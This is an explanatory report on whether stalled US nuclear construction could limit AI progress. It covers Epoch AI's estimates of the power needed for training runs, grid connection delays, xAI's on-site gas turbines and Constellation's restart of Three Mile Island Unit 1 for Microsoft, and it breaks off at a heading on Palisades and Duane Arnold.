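# Could the stall in nuclear power limit AI progress?

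## How much power AI training needs: Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that draw large and fast-growing amounts of electricity. Some developers have turned to nuclear power for part of it. The United States, home to many of the largest data centers, has barely expanded its nuclear fleet for decades, and some people conclude that this stall could limit how far AI advances. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

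1. Progress in AI needs more computation.
2. More computation needs more electric power.
3. That much more power needs new nuclear plants.
4. Regulation has stalled nuclear construction.

The conclusion follows only if every step is correct. The claims about computation and power are mostly arithmetic, which requires a few units.

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 2e25 FLOP, or 2 followed by 25 zeros.

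Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large reactor. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW supplies around a million US homes. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour. A company that spreads the same training run over twice as many days needs half the power but the same amount of energy.

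### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the research organization Epoch AI asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. GPT-4's run was larger than that of GPT-2, a rudimentary text generator from 2019, by the same ratio.

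Epoch AI's calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The servers and network around it roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth to the total, so Epoch AI counted 1,700 watts per GPU, or 27 MW for all 16,000.

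A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. If power rose in step, it would need some 135 GW, more than a tenth of all US generating capacity. But the researchers expected three trends to hold the figure down by 2030:

- GPUs had been doing about 28% more computation per watt each year, which comes to a factor of 4 over six years.
- Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, which roughly halves the power needed for the same work, a factor of 2.
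- Training runs had been getting about 20% longer each year, a factor of 3.

Together these make the 2030 run 24 times more "power-efficient", in the researchers' phrase, and the sum becomes:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

This demand is modest compared with the whole US power system, which had about 1,200 GW of installed capacity and generated 477 GW on average in 2023. The difficulty is supplying so much power to one site. Even aluminum smelters, which are among the most power-intensive industrial sites, seldom demand much more than 1 GW.

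Duration is the weakest of the three factors. Better chips and shorter number formats save energy, whereas a longer run only spreads the same energy over more days. The developer must also wait longer for a model while rivals adopt newer methods. Llama 3.1 405B took 72 days to train, so a run three times as long would take about seven months. Without the longer duration, the 2030 run would need about 17 GW.

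### What one developer could obtain

Epoch AI considered two ways to power a training run in the United States. In the simpler one, a developer trains its model on a single campus, and Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely to be possible by 2030. The bottom of that range was close to an existing deal, Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus. The top was the 5 GW that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering for a project called Stargate. Few power plants could supply 5 GW alone. The largest in the country, the Grand Coulee dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW, and owners of large plants have already committed much of their output under long-term contracts. A campus above 3 GW would probably have to draw power from the grid.

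The alternative is to spread one training run over many sites. In each batch, the GPUs process a slice of the data, work out how the model should change, and pool their results before starting the next slice, so distant sites need to synchronize only once per batch. On an 11,000 km loop of fiber joining the main US data center hubs, the signals would spend about 110 milliseconds in transit each time, which still allows 240 million batches in 300 days. Epoch AI estimated that this delay would limit a training run to about 6e31 FLOP, hundreds of times above the trend. Cable capacity sets a tighter limit, but Epoch AI expected links good enough for runs of 3e29 FLOP or more. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center.

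How much power could such a network muster? The researchers built up the answer from forecasts by utilities and analysts:

- US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15% growth a year they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
- Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would take about 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI.
- The best-equipped company might hold 33% of the AI share and devote 80% of its portion to one training run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

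Epoch AI's 80% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 2 to 45 GW, enough for training runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

The central estimates are 6 GW of demand and 8 GW of supply, a thin margin that exists only because of longer training runs. Epoch AI calculated that a 5 GW campus could reach 2e29 FLOP in about 300 days but only 7e28 in 100 days. At 8 GW, a 100-day run would reach about 1.1e29 FLOP, a little over half the trend figure. The trend is fourfold growth a year, so a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. Even the bottom of the supply range, which would allow a tenth of the trend figure, would put developers about 20 months behind. A power shortage on this scale would delay larger models, but it would limit their size indefinitely only if supply then stopped growing.

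### Why power came first, and where nuclear fits

Epoch AI examined four possible limits on AI training: the supply of power, chips, and training data, and what it called the latency wall. The latency wall arises because a model must process its batches one after another, and each takes some minimum time, however many chips are available.

| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
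| Power, single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, many sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power has the lowest range, so Epoch AI named it as the constraint likely to limit training first. Epoch AI still judged 2e29 FLOP feasible, because that figure lies inside the range. It also thought power "more malleable" than chips. Only a handful of firms make advanced chips, and new factories need scarce skills and a great deal of capital. The power industry is far less concentrated and has expanded quickly before, as when the United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, excluding permits, and power costs little compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI took slow grid connections, transmission lines that take about ten years, and politics most seriously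 as obstacles, so it assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

This analysis discusses nuclear power only briefly. The main text notes that nuclear plants take longer to build than gas or solar plants and that no full-scale nuclear plant was in progress in the United States. Two footnotes add that nuclear plants take six to eight years to build on average worldwide and that Vogtle, the latest American one, took about 14, though a few recently closed plants might reopen sooner. Several companies, including two backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were working on new designs, but these "seem unlikely to be deployed at scale by 2030."

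The forecast therefore assumes that the nuclear stall continues. Existing reactors supply some of the power, as Amazon's contract shows, but the 8 GW figure doesn't depend on new ones. If the calculation is right, AI training could stay on trend to 2030 without new reactors, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that more power requires nuclear. New reactors could matter after 2030, since any that builders start now could be running by then, and the researchers warned that adding power for data centers beyond about 100 GW would take unprecedented effort.

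### How the estimate has held up

A year later, Epoch AI revisited its estimate of demand with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that serves the power industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the largest training runs of the time at 100 to 150 MW, about four to six times the Llama figure, and projects 1 to 2 GW by 2028. For 2030, Epoch AI gave a range of 4 to 16 GW. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW is toward the lower end of that range, mainly because the new forecast assumes that training runs will lengthen more slowly and so need more power. Many runs already exceeded 100 days, and the forecasters doubted that developers would tolerate much more, so they cut the assumed lengthening to 10–20% a year. The top of their range is close to the 17 GW that the 2024 calculation gives if runs don't lengthen at all. They did not model in detail whether this much power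 could be supplied, and they cautioned that the upper end might not be feasible.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimated that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025. The 2024 estimate allotted the same amount to AI in 2030, but for the United States alone, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The methods also differ. For the later figure, Epoch AI counted the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold since 2022, assumed that all of them ran at full rated power, and multiplied by 2.5 to account for cooling, networking and the rest of the facility. A chip counts from the quarter of its sale, whether or not a data center has the power to run it.

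If half of those chips were in the United States, the share EPRI assumed in its projections, they would account for about 15 GW. This may be too high, since the same white paper put US AI capacity at only 5 GW in August 2025. Both figures cover every use of AI, and a single training run takes a small part of the total.

Expectations for 2030 have nevertheless risen considerably. The 2024 estimate left 30 GW for AI in the United States. By 2025 Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW plausible, and Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, wrote that demand could reach 100 GW if the trend continued. These figures are not fully comparable, because the first was the power that cautious supply forecasts left over for AI, while the later ones mostly extend trends in chips, spending and demand. The later figures are therefore better evidence of how much power developers want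 than of how much they will get.

Actual construction is better evidence than forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. The 2025 forecast was based on similar growth, 2.2-fold a year, in the power of the largest training runs. The record counts only computing equipment, so a site's full demand is higher. Over nearly the same period, Epoch AI found that record computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computation per watt rose roughly 40% a year, faster than the 28% used in the 2024 estimate. So far, developers have found enough power to keep pace with the forecast, without help from any new American reactor. But they still have much more to build. In April 2026, Epoch AI found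 0.3 GW running at Stargate, which by then was a program of seven US sites with more than 9 GW due by 2029.

Developers have also had less need to spread single training runs across the country than the 2024 analysis might suggest. EPRI reported successful synchronization between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. The option still matters to the nuclear argument because it reduces the power needed at each site. No American power plant can produce 10 GW, but each of a dozen sites would need less than the output of one large reactor, which a gas plant or a regional grid can supply.

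### Does progress still need larger training runs?

This report has so far assumed that AI progress needs more computation. Figures published in December 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, complicate that assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 1e26 FLOP in training. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods.

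The 2024 trend implies about 6e26 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026. According to EPRI, xAI's Grok 3 had already used roughly 4e26 by February 2025. Anthropic was thus producing leading models with at most a quarter of the computation xAI had used for Grok 3 more than a year earlier. The difference in power is also large. With Meta's 2024 hardware and schedule, a run of 1e26 FLOP would need about 70 MW, a fourteenth of one large reactor's output.

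Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

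These disclosures have limits. They describe only "most" of Anthropic's models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Anthropic may also be unusual. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data.

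A developer can need a lot of computation even if its final training run is small. According to IT之家, McCandlish still considers computing resources an important foundation of AI research and development. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which fail. Ostrovsky reported that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of three developers, including OpenAI. Serving customers takes additional computation. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect measure of power use, but an increase that large must involve much more power.

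A simple model in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, can be used to estimate how much progress a developer would lose if it could not get that power. In the model, the rate of software progress is proportional to research labor (human or AI) raised to the power 0.55, times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Halving compute while labor stays the same therefore slows progress by about 27%. The exponents are rough, but the model illustrates why compute can remain a constraint even when better algorithms drive much of the progress.

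AI progress still needs more computation, but it is the total for experiments, training and customers that has to grow, and much of that work can run wherever power is available. The 6 GW training run therefore matters less than it seemed to in 2024, and how fast the United States can connect tens of gigawatts of new data centers matters more.

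## Grid connections, permits and gas plants built at the data center

Companies have asked to build far more power plants than the United States could use. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a count by the investment bank Goldman Sachs of roughly 2,600 GW of proposed generation and storage waiting for a grid connection, more than twice the installed capacity. Developers will abandon many of these projects, but the serious ones also wait for years, as do the data centers that would use their power.

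### Why a connection takes years

A new power plant or large customer changes how electricity flows across the surrounding grid, and may overload lines some distance away. The grid operator therefore studies each project before connecting it. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* describes a procedure that is roughly the same on every major US grid:

1. The developer files a request and joins the interconnection queue, which the operator works through in order of arrival.
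2. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new project added, finds what would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrades.
3. The developer decides whether to go on at that price. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out the physical connection and quotes its cost.
5. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility begins building the upgrades.

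For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signature was 34 months, before any construction.

Much of the delay comes from the way the queue works. Regulators made it nearly free to join, so developers file speculative requests, or ask to connect the same plant in several places to see which is cheapest. They have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. A withdrawal can force grid operators to redo the studies of projects further back, because those studies assumed that the withdrawn project's upgrades would exist. After one such restudy, the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm that was already running rose from $33.5 million to $99 million. Operators now study projects in groups and demand larger deposits, but the backlog has kept growing.

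The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Most recently, Mills reported in October 2026 that plants take roughly five years to go from application to commercial operation. Large electricity users have a separate queue. In Texas, data centers seeking a connection in October 2025 totaled 143.5 GW, while peak demand on the state's main grid has never exceeded 85.9 GW.

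A project can finish the studies and still not be built. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that about 57 GW of projects had cleared the studies at PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states. But since 2020, projects totaling about 24 GW had failed there after signing agreements, largely because of refused permits, late equipment and failed financing.

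Gas turbines, and the transformers that raise a plant's output to grid voltage, now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A gas plant that once took two years to develop now takes at least four. This weakens Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, which relied on gas plants that could be finished in under two years. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) gives waits of five years or more for large turbines and high-voltage transformers. Manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember how the building boom of the early 2000s ended. Demand collapsed, and ABB, a leading transformer maker, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. Long-distance transmission lines take even longer than this equipment.

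Solar farms, gas plants and reactors all face these delays, because they all need a grid study, upgrades and transformers. If the United States had kept building reactors since the 1980s, its grid might have more spare capacity today. But a company that proposes a reactor now faces these delays in addition to licensing. Even the owner of Three Mile Island Unit 1, an existing reactor, has sought a transfer of grid rights to avoid these delays.

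### Amazon and the Susquehanna reactors

Grid rules can also delay power from a reactor that is already running, as happened with Amazon's 960 MW nuclear contract. In March 2024 Amazon bought the data center campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania from Talen Energy, the plant's majority owner, and contracted for more than a third of the plant's output. The campus would take its power directly from the plant rather than through the public grid.

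Susquehanna's interconnection agreement allowed only 300 MW of direct supply to the data center. When PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to raise the limit to 480 MW, the utilities Exelon and American Electric Power objected. They argued that the data center would still benefit from the grid without paying the charges that fund it, which could shift up to $140 million a year onto other customers. Talen replied that the data center would not use the grid at all. In November 2024 FERC rejected the amendment 2–1 because it found that PJM had not shown why this plant needed special terms.

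In June 2025 Talen and Amazon agreed on a larger version of the deal, covering 1,920 MW through 2042. The power now travels over the grid and incurs the usual transmission charges. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* cites this commitment and Microsoft's Three Mile Island contract as evidence that AI companies won't wait for government to solve the power problem. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers at power plants.

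The reactors kept running throughout, so the obstacle was a disagreement over who pays for the wires. The larger contract doesn't add any electricity either, because Susquehanna was already selling its output. Other customers must replace whatever Amazon takes with power from other sources.

### xAI's turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided the wait by generating its own power. When its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI rented gas turbines small enough to travel on trailers, parked them beside the building, and eventually had 422 MW of them. Ostrovsky reported that the company brought 140 MW of data center online in 122 days. The plan was to move to grid power once the utility had upgraded the connection, and keep the generators for emergencies. Grid power is more reliable and, on average, cheaper.

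The turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site and said that xAI had installed them without the necessary permits. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

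By then xAI was preparing to do the same thing on a larger scale. Its second data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but the turbines supplying it are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. Its complaint describes at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of at least 495 MW, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

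The federal government sided with xAI. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The court refused on October 19. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case proceed. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

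So far, xAI has got its power first and faced the legal argument afterward. Other developers may find this method harder to copy, because much of its speed came from installing turbines first and dealing with permits later. If the judge's reading stands, a power plant of this size will need a permit even if it is mounted on trailers.

### Why developers pay for expensive power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computation. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, for a $30,000 GPU, building enough generating capacity would cost up to $4,000 and running it another $2,000, so power would add up to 20% to the price of the chip. Epoch AI expected that figure to rise to about 40% by 2030. Even then, a developer that has bought the chip would lose far more by leaving it switched off than by paying for the power.

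Delay is also expensive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that each quarter's delay to a 1 GW data center costs about $10 billion in revenue, according to *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Huang sells the chips, so he has an incentive to overstate the cost. But by Epoch AI's figures, a power plant for the same site would cost about $2.4 billion. Even if Huang's estimate is four times too high, opening three months sooner would bring in about as much revenue as the plant costs.

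On-site power has also become cheaper because some AI companies now tolerate more interruptions. Without a grid connection, a power plant needs spare generators to be as reliable as the grid, and these are the main cause of cost overruns. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta targets only 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centers, which have no backup generators.

### Is power the limit now?

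Many people in the industry say that electricity is limiting American AI. Musk has called it the main bottleneck, and *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, adopts this as its premise, calling electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. But *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter by Anson Ho and colleagues, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky's later guide for Epoch AI similarly argues that US generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, that supply can be expected to respond now that demand is rising, and that companies that can afford the chips can afford the power.

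The SemiAnalysis study estimates that US grid headroom is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. Headroom is the dependable supply left after subtracting peak demand and a safety reserve. The grid operator PJM is already short. Its auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a deficit of about 6.5 GW. The study projects that the whole country will add barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year for all users, while data centers alone will add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and far more by 2030.

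But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028, much of it from fuel cells and piston engines, whose makers have expanded quickly. Getting around the shortage of large turbines, they write, "proved far easier than many had feared." They do not conclude that AI will stall, and they agree with Epoch AI that the grid is slow but developers will find power anyway.

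A better argument against Epoch AI is that on-site power has its own bottlenecks. A gas plant needs a pipeline, for example. Liu reports that local regulators blocked a permit for the pipeline to a large data center in New Mexico, and that the cloud company Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, warning that it would delay payment if the site did not open on schedule in 2028. Horton adds that portable turbines are taking longer to obtain as more data centers compete for them, and cites a Bloomberg finding that only a third of the 12 GW of data center campuses planned for 2026 were under construction. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think headlines about such delays are often overblown.

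Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* puts Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders held up by power constraints at $80 billion, though Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and stands to gain from a sense of urgency. These accounts are stronger evidence than forecasts because they describe a company that had chips and customers but lacked power.

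Other delays have little to do with electricity supply. New York State placed a moratorium on new data centers in July 2026. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. Residents' objections include noise, pollution and possible increases in their bills. Cleaner power might address some of these complaints, but residents who don't want a data center are unlikely to change their minds because its electricity comes from a reactor.

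The most pessimistic forecast here is from Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, which expects US data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to be 33 GW short, about a third of the total, even after counting on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear projects. If demand grows at the pace Goldman Sachs expects, doubling between 2025 and 2027, a shortfall of that size would put the data center build-out about 14 months behind. The delay would lengthen if supply kept growing more slowly than demand.

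Power may also matter more in 2028 than it has until now. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) summarizes a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov in which chip supply limited American AI at 2024 levels of infrastructure, but power becomes the constraint by 2028. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that bottlenecks in energy supply chains and advanced chip manufacturing have both tightened. Developers clearly lack power at particular sites today, but the evidence that a national shortage already holds back AI as a whole is much weaker, given how quickly the largest data centers have grown.

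### Solar, batteries and flexible demand

If gas runs short, developers have other options besides new reactors. Solar panels and batteries are quick to manufacture, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of each a year in the coming years. Planners count on much less than that during power shortages. Solar farms in a region all produce at about the same hours, so each new one does less to meet evening demand. Four-hour batteries help with four-hour shortages, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk is longer shortages, which they cannot cover.

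Some energy specialists propose skipping the grid and building private networks of solar panels and batteries for data centers. Horton thinks this could work at 100 MW but not at gigawatt scale, because a network that large needs the same made-to-order high-voltage transformers as the grid. If that is right, a gigawatt of on-site gas or nuclear power would face the same obstacle, since it would need those transformers too.

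Flexible demand could add more capacity than any of these, and sooner. Grid operators build for a few peak hours a year, and much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of the grid's capacity went unused for half of 2024. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down at peak times, US grids could free up 76 GW, equivalent to about 76 large reactors. That cut equals about 22 hours of full operation a year. A data center designed to run 99% of the time can already be down for about 88 hours a year, although its outages won't necessarily happen when the grid is under strain. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that gigawatts available today are worth the small loss of operating time.

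Texas has begun to write this bargain into its rules. In June 2026 its grid operator approved a framework that lets a data center connect at full size before the transmission upgrades are complete. In return, the operator can reduce the data center's power draw when lines are congested, for example from 150 MW to 100 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption in the near term. Ostrovsky is also cautious, arguing that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

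Flexible demand only gets more out of existing plants, so it can't support growth forever. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts that gas will be the main source of power in the near term. Nuclear and more solar would meet a larger share of demand after 2030, because the infrastructure for both takes far longer to build than a data center.

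## The restart of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for Microsoft

Restarting a closed reactor can be faster than building a new one because most of the plant is still standing. Constellation, which owns the largest nuclear fleet in the United States, plans to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania in 2027, with Microsoft as the customer.

### Why the reactor closed

Three Mile Island is known for the partial meltdown of its Unit 2 reactor in 1979. Unit 1 is a separate plant next to it. In its last year, Unit 1 produced power at full capacity 96.3% of the time, according to Constellation (2024). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors, had licensed it to run until April 2034, but the company closed it in September 2019 for "economic reasons".

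Unit 1 had closed mainly because gas was cheap. Shale drilling, much of it in Pennsylvania, had lowered the price of gas and therefore of electricity in the PJM market, where gas plants often set the price. A gas plant saves fuel when it runs less, but most of a reactor's costs are fixed. Unit 1 employed more than 600 people full-time, with a payroll of about $60 million a year, whatever its power sold for.

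Two other closed reactors, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, are also being prepared to restart. The Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) reports that all three reactors closed before their licenses expired, largely because their power was considered too expensive. Replacing Duane Arnold with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save Iowa customers $300 million.

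The history of these plants counts against the claim that regulation stalled nuclear power. Their licenses had years left, but their owners closed them because other power was cheaper. Safety and security rules do add to a reactor's running costs, so regulation may have played some part. The plants are returning because demand has grown and some technology companies will pay extra for large amounts of carbon-free electricity.

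### What Microsoft buys

In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would reopen Unit 1 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft had signed a 20-year power purchase agreement for the plant's output. The agreement's stated purpose is to help Microsoft match the power its data centers in PJM use with carbon-free energy.

The reactor will feed the public grid, and Microsoft's data centers will keep drawing from that grid as they do now, with no private line from the reactor. Microsoft pays for the reactor's output and matches it against its own consumption in its carbon accounts. The contract therefore doesn't connect any data center sooner, and each new one still needs its own grid connection.

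Unlike Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna plant, Microsoft's deal adds to the electricity supply, because Unit 1 produces nothing today. Contracts like Amazon's are more common. According to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026), Constellation signed agreements that quarter for about 920 MW of nuclear power, of which only 30 MW will be new.

### Repairing and relicensing a closed reactor

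Constellation began by inspecting the steam generators, the large heat exchangers that make steam for the turbine, in spring 2024 to see whether the plant was worth saving. They dated only from 2009, and the wear found had not threatened their strength or caused unacceptable leaks, according to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*. After the closure, workers had drained and cut power to most of the plant's systems but had removed no major components. The main transformers needed replacing, and the turbine, generator, cooling and control systems needed work.

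The company also had to rebuild the plant's workforce. It had filled 64% of the positions by June 2025 and more than 80% by November, with over 500 employees, according to Constellation (2025). New operators train on a simulator of the control room, which the NRC inspects.

The legal problem is more unusual because NRC rules contain no procedure for restarting a reactor that its owner has closed for good. When an owner closes a reactor this way, it certifies to the NRC that it has permanently stopped operating the reactor and has removed the fuel. The license remains in force, but it no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel in it. The rules don't forbid a restart, as the agency acknowledged in 2021 when it turned down a petition for new rules.

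Constellation has therefore assembled a route from existing procedures. Moore, in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*, describes it from the company's side, as the head of its licensing work on the restart:

1. In November 2024 Constellation asked for an exemption that would let it withdraw the two certifications.
2. Between July and October 2025 it requested three license amendments. One restores the operating license and the technical limits that go with it, and the others restore the emergency plan and the security plan.
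3. In February 2026 the NRC opened a single opportunity to request a hearing on the package.
4. In February 2027 the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) are to grade an emergency exercise at the plant and in the surrounding counties.
5. Constellation then reports that the plant is ready, and the NRC rules on the exemption and amendments together.
6. If the NRC approves, Constellation withdraws the certifications and can load fuel.

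In the second quarter of 2026, the NRC granted a separate amendment that allows Constellation to receive new fuel and keep it on site. In September, the agency completed its environmental review with a "finding of no significant impact", according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), so it does not have to prepare a much longer environmental impact statement. The NRC had not announced a decision on the main package by early December 2026, and Moore says none is due until after the February exercise.

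### The transfer of 760 MW of grid rights

Unit 1 supplied the regional grid for 45 years, but Constellation still had to apply to PJM for a new connection. PJM agreed that the reactor could reconnect in 2027, but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of its power could take until after 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). RTO Insider, citing Constellation's filing, reported that these upgrades included hundreds of miles of new high-voltage lines, some as far away as West Virginia. Kearney reported for Reuters that PJM had first said no power would reach the grid until 2031.

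Constellation found a way around the wait through its Eddystone plant near Philadelphia. Two 380 MW units there, both about 50 years old, burn gas and oil. The company had planned to retire them in May 2025, but the US Department of Energy (DOE) issued a series of emergency orders to keep them running. The units held 760 MW of capacity interconnection rights, which entitle a plant to have the grid deliver that much of its power when supply is tight. A plant without these rights can still sell electricity when the lines have room, but it can't sell capacity, PJM's term for a promise to be available in a shortage.

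In March 2026 Constellation asked FERC to waive PJM's rules so it could transfer the rights from Eddystone to the reactor. It argued that Eddystone could comply with the emergency orders without them. FERC agreed on June 1, over the objections of PJM's independent market monitor, according to Utility Dive. Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026) reports that the commission found the transfer would "reduce or eliminate" the transmission projects the reactor depended on.

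Constellation's executives had said that the reactor could restart in 2027 even if FERC refused the transfer. But it might then have run for years without being able to deliver its full output. The 760 MW covers about 91% of the reactor's 835 MW.

The grid could thus have delayed the restart longer than the nuclear regulator. If the NRC approves the package in spring 2027, its review will have taken about two and a half years from the first filing, while the power lines might not have been ready until the end of 2030. In November 2025, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, praised FERC and the DOE but said that "utilities and grid operators are moving too slowly".

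Few other projects could copy this solution, because Constellation happened to own an old plant on the same grid with almost exactly the rights it needed. It is fair to count all 835 MW of the reactor as added capacity, even though it takes over rights that belonged to 760 MW of gas and oil units at Eddystone, because Constellation wanted to close those units anyway.

### Cost and schedule

The restart will cost about $1.6 billion, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026). That is about $1,900 per kilowatt of capacity, somewhat less than the roughly $2,400 that Epoch AI's figures imply for a new power plant at a data center. The DOE is lending Constellation $1 billion of the total at a lower interest rate than the company could otherwise get.

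Constellation first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028 and now expects to do so in 2027. In July 2026, federal officials spoke of power by mid-2027, but Dominguez said in August that it would come in the second half of that year. Either date would be about three years after the announcement. Constellation also intends to seek a license extension to 2054, so the reactor could keep running after Microsoft's contract ends.

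### Palisades and Duane Arnold

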